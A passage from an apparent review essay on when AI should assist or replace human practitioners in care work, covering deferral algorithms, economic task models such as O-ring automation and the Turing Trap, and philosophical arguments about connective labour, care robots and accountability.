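With 70% overlap, a weak AI makes the doctor's decisions worse because it mostly repeats what she knows. The AI begins to help at 80 cues, and by 106 cues it does better without her, so the two complement each other only between those points.

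With 90% overlap there is no such range. The doctor should work alone until the AI has 100 cues, as many as she has, and the AI should take over from then on. In this example, this direct switch happens whenever overlap is above 75%. The boundary is higher for doctors with more knowledge of their own, and would be 87.5% for a doctor with 300 cues.

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation wins at every level of overlap once AI is good enough. They state openly that this assumes people do not get better at using AI. In the bottom row of the table, a doctor who knew how far the AI's evidence overlapped with hers, and weighted it correctly, would have an error of 32.7, slightly lower than the AI's 33.3. A doctor who weights the evidence correctly never does worse than the AI alone, so misuse is the only reason to automate in this model, and training that reduces misuse would delay the point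 at which the AI should take over.

The conclusion also holds only if the AI can acquire enough cues. Amin and colleagues argue that overlap stays roughly constant as AI improves, because the AI draws at random on a fixed pool of accessible evidence. But if overlap is 40% and that pool contains only 150 relevant cues, the AI never reaches 171, and the doctor with AI always stays ahead even though she keeps double-counting. This could matter in work such as child protection, where a social worker learns things on a home visit that nobody writes down. Cameras, microphones or better record-keeping would enlarge the pool.

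One remedy, suggested by the economist Alex Moehring in an interview with MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, is to train AI systems to focus on information that the human isn't already using. Such a system might be less accurate alone than one trained in the usual way, and so score lower on benchmarks, but be more useful to the practitioner.

### Deferral

An organisation can also avoid the misuse of advice by not giving any. Under deferral, the AI decides some cases and passes the rest to a human, who decides them without its help. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed a way for an AI system to learn which cases to pass. The system minimises the total, over all past cases, of

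(1 − s) × AI's loss + s × human's loss,

where s is 1 if the system passes the case and 0 if it decides.

Older systems could also decline to answer, but their designers set a fixed penalty for each refusal, so the systems passed on the cases they were least sure about, regardless of how well the human would do on them. Madras and colleagues use the example of melanomas without pigment, which are hard to recognise. Suppose the AI misdiagnoses 30% of these and 5% of ordinary cases, while the doctor misdiagnoses 40% and 2%. A system that defers based only on its own uncertainty will send the doctor the unpigmented cases, where the doctor does worse than the AI. A system that learns to defer will keep those and send the ordinary ones. It can also keep more of the cases from a group of patients the doctor is biased against.

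Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the rule that minimises errors. The system should defer when

probability that the expert is right ≥ probability of the AI's most likely answer,

with both probabilities based on the data that the AI has about the case.

To learn this rule, their system treats "defer" as one more possible answer. It trains on past cases, each with its data, the true answer and the expert's decision. Training raises the score of the true answer in every case, and also raises the score of "defer" if the expert was right. Suppose an X-ray has a 70% chance of showing pneumonia, and the radiologist reads 80% of similar X-rays correctly. With enough training, the scores approach 0.39 for pneumonia, 0.17 for no pneumonia and 0.44 for "defer", which are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8 divided by their sum. "Defer" has the highest score,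 so the radiologist gets the case.

Mozannar and Sontag show that it can be better to train an AI and the rule for deferring to an expert together than separately. The simpler, separate method trains the AI on all the cases, estimates the expert's accuracy and sends each case to whichever is more likely to be right. This can fail when the AI is a simple model or has little data. In their example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases. An AI trained on all the cases has to fit both groups and fits neither. With joint training, the system can leave the larger group to the expert and specialise in the smaller one.

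*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* raises the question of how the human could be more likely than the AI to be right. As with Meehl's clinicians, either the human must know something the AI doesn't, or the AI must fall short of the ideal.

### The limits of deferral

Deferral requires expensive data. For each training case, the designers must have both the human's decision and a true answer from another source, such as a panel of three radiologists. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that they need these records if they want a guarantee.

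Even with the data, finding a good division can be computationally hard. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) study AI classifiers and deferral rules that are both linear, meaning that each compares a weighted sum of a case's features with a threshold. They prove that even when some linear classifier and deferral rule together make no errors, no fast algorithm can always find a pair that does noticeably better than a coin toss, unless NP = RP. NP = RP would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check has a fast randomised algorithm, which most complexity theorists doubt. Campagner and colleagues cite a result by De Toni and colleagues that achieving complementarity through deferral is computationally infeasible in general.

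These results concern the hardest instances of the problem. Mozannar and colleagues also give a method that finds the best linear pair exactly for moderately sized problems, and a faster approximate method that performed well on a range of real datasets. If a hospital's deferral system performs poorly, a good division of the cases may still exist.

A more basic limit of deferral is that either the human or the AI decides each case alone, so nobody combines their evidence. In the rare disease example, treatment was justified only when both the doctor and the AI flagged a patient, so a deferral system would treat no one. Mozannar and colleagues see this separation as an advantage, because a human who never sees the AI's answer can't rely on it too much. Deferral is therefore most attractive where people use advice badly and where the human and the AI are good at different cases. It wastes information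 when they have different evidence about the same case.

Deferral methods also usually assume that the human's accuracy on a case doesn't depend on which other cases the system sends. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues found evidence against this in *Too Much of the Same* (2026). They first showed that deferral systems send humans a disproportionate share of rare conditions. In a set of chest X-rays where about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung, three systems that deferred about 10% of all cases deferred between 38% and 48% of the cases of collapsed lung.

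Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 people to each sort 150 images of galaxies into two types. People who received mostly one type were less accurate on that type than people who received a more balanced mixture, and this held for both types. Pesenti and colleagues think that participants expected a mixture and began to doubt their own correct answers after a long run of the same one, as students do in multiple-choice exams. Trained radiologists may be less affected than volunteers looking at galaxies. Still, radiologists' accuracy on a hospital's ordinary cases may differ from their accuracy on the cases that a deferral system selects.

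### Choosing which predictions to show

An organisation can show the AI's advice only on cases where it is likely to help. In *Should I stay or should I show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) estimate how much the advice would reduce the average person's chance of error on each case. They prove that the best policy shows the advice where this reduction is largest, within the organisation's budget, and never where the advice would increase the chance of error. The estimates require decisions on each training case from both people who saw the advice and people who did not. If the estimates are bad, the policy can be worse than never showing advice.

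In two user studies, their policy did at least as well as letting participants choose when to see the advice, though its advantage varied between tasks. Further analysis suggested that participants were less inclined to follow advice they hadn't requested, so a system that picks the right moments to advise may still lose some of the benefit.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, give a method for jointly choosing which predictions to show and which cases to automate. It is based on one measured curve, V(x), the share of cases that people classify correctly when shown an AI probability of x that the answer is "true". Alone, the AI is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The organisation should automate a case when that number is higher than V(x), and otherwise give it to a person. If V is convex (curved upwards like a bowl), the person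 should see the AI's exact probability. With other shapes, it can be better to show some probabilities less precisely or hide them.

To estimate the curve, Agarwal and colleagues asked 1,501 people to each judge whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, and they saw a calibrated probability that each statement was true from GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. When the AI's probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, 12 percentage points more often than the AI alone would have been. When it was 81%, they were right about 79% of the time and would have done slightly better by agreeing with the AI. Because the curve was roughly convex, the best policy was to let the AI decide when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and to give people the remaining statements along with its probability.

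About 2,000 new participants then tried five policies, and Agarwal and colleagues compared the results with what the curve had predicted.

| Who decides | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People, without AI advice | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People, with one of three AI signals (low, middle or high) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without advice | 74.8% | 74.7% |
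| AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. People who saw its advice on every statement did slightly worse, so sharing every decision did not produce complementarity. Complementarity did arise when the AI decided the statements it was sure about and people decided the rest. Showing people the AI's probability on those remaining statements added only 0.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Dividing the statements also left little useful information unused, since a statistical rule that combined participants' own judgments with the AI's probabilities reached only 75.3%.

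Where the law or public opinion requires people to decide every case, the advice improved performance by more than three points, and three coarse signals worked as well as exact probabilities.

Participants lost accuracy mainly because they were overconfident in their own evidence. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight people gave to the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. Radiologists in an earlier experiment instead gave the AI too little weight. Correlation neglect is therefore only one possible source of the penalty in Amin and colleagues' equation, and training that corrects it may not help a group with a different bias.

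The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. A message of "70%" must have the same effect whether the AI gives every such case 70%, or gives half of them 50% and the other half 90% and reports the average.

This approach can fail badly when the human and the AI have the same information. Suppose an AI reports "50%" because it has no information about a case. The human has none either, and is right half the time. Now suppose the AI reports "50%" for a mixture of true and false statements that both it and the human can tell apart. The human is now always right, although the AI's report is the same. The approach is therefore riskiest where their information overlaps most, as it may when a radiologist and an AI read the same scan.

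Overlap seems to have been low in the fact-checking experiment. The correlation between the AI's probabilities and those of people working without it was 0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones. Even so, the curve underestimated the accuracy of people without advice by 1.6 points, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also a little easier for people.

Because the curve describes people and not the AI, Agarwal and colleagues could use it to predict the effect of a better model without running a new experiment. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, classified 86.4% of the statements correctly when it could search the web. With this model, the best policy would assign 13.9% of the statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and its advantage over full automation would shrink from 2.3 points to 0.4. If people still decided every case with the AI's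 advice, accuracy would be 83.0%, compared with 86.4% for the AI alone.

This prediction fits Amin and colleagues' claim that automation eventually becomes the better choice, and it relies on the same assumption. It assumes that people would respond to a probability from the 2026 model as participants responded to one from GPT-4o in 2024, even after seeing how much more often the new model was right.

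## Economic theory: which tasks and jobs are assisted and which are automated

The fact-checking experiment involved a single task, judging statements. A nurse or a teacher does dozens of tasks in a day, so their employer has to choose which ones to give to AI, and each choice affects what the rest of the job is worth.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists often describe a job as a bundle of tasks and ask whether a machine can do or help with each one. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a 2026 model of the US economy from the company that makes the AI system Claude, uses a nurse as an example. The nurse still washes patients herself. AI helps her draft discharge instructions, and it records vital signs and orders supplies without her. She also gains a new task, reviewing the AI's decisions about which patients are most urgent.

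Automating part of a job can raise the value of the person who does the rest. Suppose the result of a consultation is the quality of the diagnosis multiplied by the quality of the explanation given to the patient. If the diagnosis scores 0.6, improving the explanation from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.06 to the result. If AI raises the diagnosis to 0.9, the same improvement adds 0.09. Economists call this an O-ring model, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes the economist David Autor, who argued in 2015 that when machines make some steps more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

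Automation can also lower the value of a worker's labour if it takes over a scarce skill and leaves a common one. *The Turing Transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) gives the example of London taxi drivers, most of whom studied for three or four years to memorise the city's streets. Phone navigation then let other drivers find their way without that training. Taxi drivers were left with the skill of driving, which millions of people have, and their wages fell.

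### Time and the order of tasks

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds the worker's limited time to the O-ring model. Suppose a social worker has six hours for a home visit, a risk assessment and a report. The quality of each task is the hours she spends on it divided by three, up to a maximum of 1, and the quality of the case is the product of the three qualities. AI can do the report or the assessment at a quality of 0.6.

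| What AI does | Quality of each task she does | Quality of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| The report | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| The report and the assessment | 1.00 | 0.36 |

The AI writes a slightly worse report than she would, but the case turns out twice as well because she has more time for the other two tasks. Handing over the assessment as well does harm, because she can't use the extra time.

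Gans and Goldfarb show that workers' income can rise under partial automation, because the tasks they keep become more valuable. They conclude that "exposure" indices, which add up how many of a job's tasks AI could do, overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other in this way.

The order of tasks also matters. In the model in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), AI can do several consecutive steps while a worker checks only the last one. Suppose a nurse has to summarise a patient's notes and then write a referral letter, and checking an AI attempt at either takes her ten minutes. AI gets the letter right 90% of the time, so a good letter takes her about 11 minutes on average. It gets the summary right only 80% of the time, so a good summary would take her 12.5 minutes, and it is faster to write it herself in 8. But if AI does both steps and she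 checks only the letter, the two tasks together take her an average of 10 / (0.9 × 0.8), or about 14 minutes, compared with 19 if she writes the summary herself and uses AI only for the letter.

AI takes over a step that the nurse does more cheaply, because that step is next to one that AI does well. The saving depends on her catching mistakes in the summary when she checks the letter, and she could easily miss an allergy that the summary left out.

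Demirer and colleagues found patterns of AI use that fit the model. AI does consecutive steps far more often than would happen by chance, and it is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones. AI does fewer of the steps that suit it when they are scattered through a process. If paperwork in care work alternates with patient contact, a simple count of tasks will overstate how much of the work employers can automate.

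### Between-task and within-task complementarity

For tasks that involve judgment, an employer can use a person, an AI, or a person with AI advice. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025), in *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, model which is best. They distinguish two kinds of complementarity:

- *Between-task complementarity* is high when people and AI are good at different tasks, like the doctor and the AI with type A and type B patients. It favours automation, since AI can take the tasks it is better at and leave the others to people.
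- *Within-task complementarity* is high when a person can tell right advice from wrong advice on the same task. It favours augmentation.

Let r be the chance that someone who would have been wrong accepts right advice, and w the chance that someone who would have been right accepts wrong advice. Let R be the AI's odds of being right divided by the person's odds. As long as r is larger than w, advice improves on the person alone when

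R > w / r,

and the AI alone does better than the person with advice when

R > (1 − w) / (1 − r).

Augmentation is best between these two values. The table applies the formulas to a person who is right 80% of the time alone.

| Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | AI accuracy at which augmentation is best |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | None |
| 60% | 40% | 73% to 86% |
| 75% | 25% | 57% to 92% |

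A person who accepts right and wrong advice equally often should either work alone or leave the task to the AI. The formulas will overstate the benefit of augmentation where the person and the AI misread the same scans, because they assume that the two err independently on any one task.

The comparison so far ignores what else the person could be doing. Suppose a radiologist and an AI are each right 80% of the time, and the radiologist accepts 60% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice. Over 100 scans, the radiologist with advice gets about 83 right and the AI alone gets 80. If skipping those scans let the radiologist make four correct decisions elsewhere, automation would give 84 correct decisions in total. The hospital should then automate the scans, even though the radiologist and the AI together read them more accurately. In a scenario from Fügener and colleagues, people and AI find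 the same tasks hard, and each freed person adds 0.1 correct decisions elsewhere. Automation is then best for every task unless people accept right advice more than about twice as often as wrong advice.

A test of the framework used data from an earlier experiment in which online workers sorted 100 images into ten classes. People alone were right about 68% of the time, the AI 77%, and people with its advice about 80%. In simulations, the best division of labour reached about 88% with the same number of people. The AI handled the 64 easiest images alone, one person with AI advice handled each of the next 16, and groups of about four people without AI handled each of the hardest 20. By the paper's accounting, about 17 of the 20 percentage points gained over people alone came from substituting AI for people and 3 came from moving people to harder images, while augmentation had a slightly negative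 effect.

Online workers can move freely from one image to another, but a nurse who no longer does triage can't take over surgery, and her employer may cut her post instead of giving her other work.

### The Turing Trap

An employer who divides tasks in the most accurate or cheapest way may still leave workers worse off. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, therefore argues for steering AI towards augmentation. Indispensable workers can insist on a share of what they help to produce. Once a machine replicates their skills, their income depends on whoever controls the machine, and they may no longer have the economic or political power to change that. A society stuck in this position is in the "Turing Trap", named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human. Brynjolfsson thinks the test has encouraged researchers to imitate people when they could be extending what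 people can do.

Brynjolfsson gives several reasons why markets automate too much. Using a machine for one existing task is simpler than redesigning the work, labour is usually a company's largest cost, and the company doesn't bear the harm that unemployment does to a town. Automating existing work may also create less value than making new things possible. For example, if the ancient Greeks had automated all their jobs, including chanting for the sick, they would have had plenty of leisure but no modern medicine.

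Autor and Manyika (2025), in *A Better Way to Think About AI*, argue for assistance on grounds of safety and performance. They claim that a tool that tries to automate a task and fails makes a bad assistant. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot switched itself off. The crew, who had little recent practice at flying by hand, stalled a working aircraft, which then crashed. A head-up display, by contrast, projects flight data into the pilot's line of sight while the pilot keeps flying. Airlines have found that planes have fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with these displays than when they use automatic landing.

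Autor and Manyika accept that automation is better for some tasks, such as changing gears in a car. Their argument applies where people must take over when the machine fails, and it weakens as AI needs people to take over less often. It could still hold for a system that fails rarely but disastrously, because they would get little practice.

### The reply: automation can open jobs to others

Agrawal and colleagues reply that automating one person's task can augment someone else. Suppose one person knows a city's streets and two others can only drive. Each has two hours to work, and any of them could earn 0.60 elsewhere. The expert spends one hour navigating and one driving, and produces 1 unit of output. If AI does the navigating, all three can drive for both hours. Suppose that separating the two tasks wastes 30% of the output, and that the AI costs 40% of what is left. Each person then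 produces

2 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.84.

If workers receive all of this, the two newcomers earn 0.84 instead of 0.60, and the three together earn 2.52 instead of at most 2.20. Agrawal and colleagues call this a "Turing Transformation". Without the newcomers, the AI would produce less than the expert and would mainly weaken the expert's position in pay negotiations, which would be a Turing Trap.

The comparison assumes the firm uses AI for everybody or for nobody. With these numbers, the expert could still produce 1 unit without AI, so the expert's pay has to fall only if competition from the newcomers lowers fares. The newcomers' gain also depends on the price of the AI. If its owner charged 57% instead of 40%, the newcomers would be back to about 0.60 and the owner would have their gain. The reply therefore shows that automation can help workers, but it doesn't remove Brynjolfsson's concern about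 who controls the machine.

In care work, the same AI could assist some workers and automate tasks that others do. A system that diagnoses well might let nurses treat patients who now wait for a doctor, while reducing what doctors can charge for diagnosis.

### What happens in practice

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents while a company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the best agents became only slightly faster and their quality fell slightly.

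This fits the argument that AI can spread a scarce skill to more workers. It also illustrates Brynjolfsson's concern, because the tool learned from the conversations of skilled agents, who do not own it. The study measured the gain over humans working alone, but did not test how well the AI would have served customers by itself.

Businesses now automate some customer-service work. Anthropic (2026) reports that tasks such as handling billing problems are common where companies build Claude into their own software. The report is part of the *Anthropic Economic Index*, a series on how people use Claude. The Index counts a conversation as automated if the user hands over a task with little further input, and as augmented if the user works through it with Claude, asks Claude to check something or tries to learn.

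In September 2025, Anthropic classified 77% of business uses through its programming interface as automated, compared with about 50% of uses in its chat app. According to Anthropic's *Economic Research*, 52% of chat conversations in November 2025 were augmented and 45% were automated. The trade news site PPC Land reported that the augmented share reached 53% in February 2026. Automated use through the programming interface fell sharply over the same months, a drop that PPC Land attributes to a change in how workflows are classified.

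The newest edition, from June 2026, examines how much people leave to Claude's judgment. Anthropic found that a typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while a typical session in Claude Code, its programming agent, took a single human prompt. About two-thirds of the overall difference in autonomy between the two products came from people delegating more of the same tasks to Claude Code. So how much people delegate depends partly on the product, as well as on what the AI can do.

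The Index measures how people interact with Claude, and a conversation it classes as "automated" can still leave the decision with a practitioner. A teacher who tells Claude to write a quiz and then discards half the questions still decides what to ask her pupils. The data are also weak evidence about care work, because computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of chat conversations in February 2026.

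Employment records give some support to the O-ring prediction. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Hiring managers put more weight on judgment and autonomy, but junior staff made up a smaller share of technical hires. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. The people whose work gains value may therefore be those who already have jobs.

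### What task models leave out

These models leave out much of what work means to workers. Gans (2026), in *Replaceable but Employed*, argues that automation can reduce the value of work before it eliminates any jobs. A developer who publicly demonstrates a machine may reduce the value of the work it could replace, even while people still do that work.

The models also don't include the relationship between a practitioner and a client as a separate element. An economist could add it as one more task, and an O-ring model would then predict that it becomes more important as AI takes over the others. In the nurse example, automating the records would give her more time with each patient, provided her employer didn't assign her more patients. But this treats the relationship as separate from the tasks that AI takes over. A nurse who measures a man's blood pressure may also notice that he is frightened,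 and he may get used to confiding in her. If a machine takes over the measurement, she may need more than the few minutes it saves to win the same trust. Some philosophers go further and argue that relationships cannot be split into tasks.

The closest equivalent in these models is the output that the firm in Agrawal and colleagues' paper loses when it separates two tasks. In the taxi example, the firm notices the 30% loss because it has less to sell. A clinic paid per appointment may lose its patients' trust without losing income, and would then automate as if the loss were zero.

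## Philosophical argument: why care work might need a human practitioner

Several philosophers, lawyers and sociologists argue that care work should keep its human practitioners for the sake of things that financial accounts and accuracy scores don't measure. Trust, for example, affects a clinic's accounts only when losing it costs money, and it doesn't affect accuracy scores at all. Their arguments start from different premises: that people disagree about what the work is for, that clients need another person's attention, that caring is more than a set of services, and that someone must be accountable for a decision. Any of these can be right even if the others are wrong.

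### Contested goals and professional judgment

In *New Laws of Robotics* (2020), the legal scholar Frank Pasquale proposes four rules for the people who build AI and robots. The first is that these systems should complement professionals, not replace them. Pasquale would still let machines take over dangerous or degrading work, as long as the people who do it now receive fair pay and a route into other roles. For example, he accepts robots that cut meat but thinks we should hesitate before adopting robotic day care.

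*Professional Judgment in an Era of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2019) argues that practitioners should stay involved even in cases that look routine. Software needs a goal to optimise, but people reasonably disagree about the goals of medicine and teaching, and settling them with the patient or pupil is part of the practitioner's job. The cases where such a disagreement will matter are also very hard to identify in advance.

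In one of his examples, a patient with advanced heart failure will probably die within three months without open-heart surgery, which offers a 10% chance of living eleven more months. If failed surgery means immediate death, surgery gives the patient 1.1 months on average, so a system that maximised expected survival would probably advise against it. But a patient who wants to attend a daughter's wedding in six months has a 10% chance of doing so with surgery and almost no chance without it.

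Expert guidelines don't remove the disagreement. At least five exist for congestive heart failure alone. When people began to use guidelines as evidence in malpractice cases, doctors who usually worked with the defence wrote permissive ones, and those who usually worked with plaintiffs wrote strict ones. Fixed measures of success can also distort the work. Surgeons rated on thirty-day survival can improve their scores by refusing the sickest patients.

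Pasquale also has a political reason. In an interview with Lawrence Joseph for *Commonweal*, he argued that only a few companies have the data and money to build a robot doctor, so replacing doctors would give those companies outsized influence over the future of medicine. Many more developers could build tools that assist doctors, and doctors would keep some control over their field.

The heart-failure case also points to a weakness in the argument about goals. Once software knows about the wedding, it can compare the options against that goal. A current language model can ask patients what matters to them, and it may have more time for the conversation than a cardiologist. Pasquale wrote before such models were widely used. His claim about identifying cases in advance is empirical, and he offers no test of it. A clinic could have software ask every patient about their priorities and refer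 anyone who seemed unsure to a doctor.

The political reason is harder to answer this way, because it gets stronger as the software improves. If one company's model holds that conversation with millions of patients, whoever trains it influences which options they all hear about first. Doctors also steer their patients, but not all in the same direction, and a patient can ask for a second opinion. The legal theorist Sylvie Delacroix defends a similar presumption for lawyers. She argues that better and more accessible services don't by themselves justify automating a whole profession, and that designers should aim to help professionals meet their particular responsibilities.

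### Being seen by another person

The sociologist Allison Pugh argues that teachers, doctors and therapists give people the experience of being seen by someone, as well as instruction or treatment. She calls this part of the job "connective labor". The practitioner listens with empathy, manages her own emotions so that the other person can open up, and reflects back what she has understood. Pugh's book *The Last Human Job* (2024) draws on about a hundred interviews, mostly with practitioners in these three professions, and 300 hours of observation in clinics, schools, therapy sessions and a robotics laboratory, according to Thomé's review *The Irreducible Link* (2025).

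Pugh argues that the relationship between practitioner and client has both instrumental and intrinsic value. In *The Unique Magic That Happens When Two People Come Together*, an interview with Elizabeth Fetterolf, Pugh calls the relationship the engine of tasks such as teaching algebra or treating diabetes. If that is right, an organisation that leaves no room for the relationship will get worse results. Experiments can test this instrumental claim, and some have compared how people respond to the same comforting message with and without an AI label.

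The intrinsic claim is that recognition between two people is valuable whatever else it produces. If a machine can't take part in it, something is lost when a machine replaces a teacher, even if pupils learn just as much algebra. Comparing their test scores would not reveal this loss.

Pasquale suggested to Joseph that a machine can't take part in care because care requires a carer who could abandon it. A nurse who sits with a frightened patient could have stayed at her desk, and her choice shows him that he matters to her. A robot sits there because someone programmed it to. A nurse on shift is doing what her employer requires, but she can do it warmly or coldly, and patients notice which.

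Other people's attention can also hurt. Pugh accepts in the interview with Fetterolf that people are more honest with computers and trust them not to judge, but also that practitioners brush patients off and some patients don't get the time or the pain medication they deserve. A man who is ashamed of his drinking may tell a machine the truth and lie to his doctor. If his diagnosis depends on the answer, the machine will have better information.

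She replies that well-intentioned people in bad settings cause much of this harm, so the remedy is to change the settings. Thomé adds, in summarising the book, that recognition without human judgment also lacks human value. This argument is persuasive about comforting a patient, but less so about taking a medical history. The man may prefer to describe his drinking to a machine because nobody is there, and still want a person with him when he hears how the drinking has damaged his liver.

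Most of Pugh's interviewees were practitioners, who have an interest in believing that nobody can replace them. Her evidence is strongest on what the work means to them and weaker on how often their clients feel seen. Thomé also objects that people use the same skills in politics and sales, which the book mentions only in passing.

The argument also does not support keeping a practitioner who has no time to connect with anyone. Pugh describes how employers turn the work into scripts and data entry, which crowd out the relationship and make the job easier to automate later. In an essay for TIME, she therefore calls for limits on caseloads and working hours, and for labels on AI that deals with emotions.

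### Care ethics: the phases of care and the carer's own good

Care ethics is a branch of moral philosophy that starts from people's dependence on one another. In 1990 Berenice Fisher and the political theorist Joan Tronto divided care into four phases: noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, doing the work, and the response of the person cared for, which shows whether the work met the need. Tronto later added a fifth, "caring with", which requires a society to meet its needs for care in a way that fits its commitments to justice and equality.

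Machines can do parts of care work. A sensor can detect that a care-home resident has fallen, and a hoist can lift her. Someone still has to take responsibility for her safety and find out whether she is in pain or embarrassed afterwards. A carer often handles several phases of care at once, such as noticing a bruise while washing a resident, so if a machine takes over the washing, the home needs another way to notice bruises.

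This is a good reason to be careful about dividing the work, but it doesn't prove that every phase needs a person. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher restates the general case against care robots: good care requires certain features, and widespread use of robots would make it impossible to provide them all. He then asks which features robots would block, and why. Some, such as adherence to a professional code of ethics, seem unrelated to robots.

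Vallor (2011) argues in *Carebots and Caregivers* that caring for someone gives the carer moral goods that belong to the practice itself, and that these count alongside the effects on the recipient. A son who looks after his father may become more patient and come to accept that he too will need help one day. If a robot does all the caregiving, the son loses that chance, even if his father is just as well off.

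One could object that a sick man does not exist to improve his son's character. Caring can also wear people down, and the burden falls mostly on women, many of whom also have paid jobs. Vallor allows for this, since she thinks robots could deprive carers of these goods in some settings and help them go on caring in others. A son who no longer has to lift his father might be able to keep him at home for another year. Her argument therefore supports robots that assist carers and opposes only those that leave carers with nothing to do.

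### Care robots and deception

Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, argue that it is unethical to use robots as companions or to provide emotional care. Their reasoning goes like this:

- Genuine care includes responses such as sympathy and tears, which make sense only between beings who share human frailties. Robots can at best imitate these responses.
- People who feel loved by a robot are therefore usually mistaken about it, sometimes without being aware of the belief.
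- People want to be loved, and not merely to believe that they are. Most would refuse to swap their lives for a pleasant simulation.
- An illusion of love is therefore not a real benefit, and anyone who sets out to create it is manipulating the person, however kindly.

But human carers also deceive people. Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023) point out in *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* that carers often need white lies and misdirection. A carer might tell a widow with dementia that her husband is at work, because she would grieve afresh each time she heard that he had died. If this is acceptable, a robot companion can't be wrong just because it deceives. One could answer that the carer lies out of concern for the widow. The objection would then be that the robot has no concern for her, which would apply even if she knew exactly what the robot was.

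Some people enjoy robots without being deceived about them. Sparrow and Sparrow compare this to an interesting view from the window, which is better than a blank wall but a poor substitute for company. Pasquale's second rule, that AI should not "counterfeit humanity", would at least let people know they are dealing with a machine. It would do less for people with advanced dementia, who may not understand or remember what a label means.

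Sparrow and Sparrow also make an economic argument, which applies even to robots that deceive nobody. They expect managers to use robots to reduce staff, whatever the designers intended, because wages made up 75–80% of operating costs in Australian high-care homes. For many frail people, the staff who wash them or clean their rooms are their only regular company. A cleaner also asks residents where they want the armchair, and this feels like a choice partly because another person respects their wish. A cleaning robot could therefore leave a resident lonelier and with less sense of control.

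On this argument, the same machine can be good or bad depending on how the care home staffs its shifts. Suppose a lifting robot saves each of eight carers one hour in an eight-hour shift. The home can use that time to give its residents eight more hours of company a day, or it can employ seven carers instead of eight.

Sparrow and Sparrow propose to decide which robots are acceptable by asking older people, after they have heard from experts on both sides and considered real alternatives such as shorter visits from human carers. They expect most of the proposed robots to fail this test, though they acknowledge that participants in one nursing-home trial were enthusiastic. In a later paper, *Robots in aged care*, Sparrow (2015) argues that care entirely by robots would be a dystopia because welfare has objective elements and is more than happiness. Anyone who accepts this argument has to say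 what should happen if well-informed residents choose the robots anyway.

### Answering to the person affected

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the philosopher John Tasioulas (2024) develops the argument from accountability in the case of judges. A person subject to a serious decision has reason to want it made by someone who has weighed the reasons, committed to an answer and will stand behind it. Tasioulas argues that AI as we know it can't make such a commitment, so people lose something of value when it replaces a judge, even if its verdict is correct. He cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reported that the offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even though they knew a human might make more errors, while she herself would prefer the algorithm.

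The machine must base its decisions on good reasons, not just supply reasons. Tasioulas describes an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies partly by checking for snow in the picture, so its answer could be right without a good basis. A system might also write a convincing legal justification that played no part in its decision. Human judges may do the same, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that algorithms are in some respects less opaque than human reasoning.

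Tasioulas applies the idea to medicine through a passage in Plato's *Laws* that describes two kinds of doctor. One explains the illness, learns from the patient and treats only with consent. The other prescribes by trial and error, without explaining or listening, and hurries off to the next patient. Tasioulas likens the second to a machine-learning system, but Plato was describing a human being, so a patient can lack an answerable doctor even in a fully staffed hospital.

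Defenders of AI reply that people are still responsible, because people designed the system and chose to use it. Pasquale's fourth rule would make this explicit by requiring every AI system to identify its creator, controller and owner. An injured patient would then know whom to sue. But as Tasioulas points out, answering for a system in general is different from answering for the decision in one person's case, and the company's engineers never considered this patient.

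The legal scholar Eugene Volokh holds that a judge's sense of responsibility matters only as a means to fair and accurate results. The American asylum system shows why this view is attractive. In one study of randomly assigned applications, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%. An applicant refused by the stricter judge had a person answerable for the decision, but would probably have preferred a different judge. Tasioulas leaves open how much answerability should weigh against correct outcomes.

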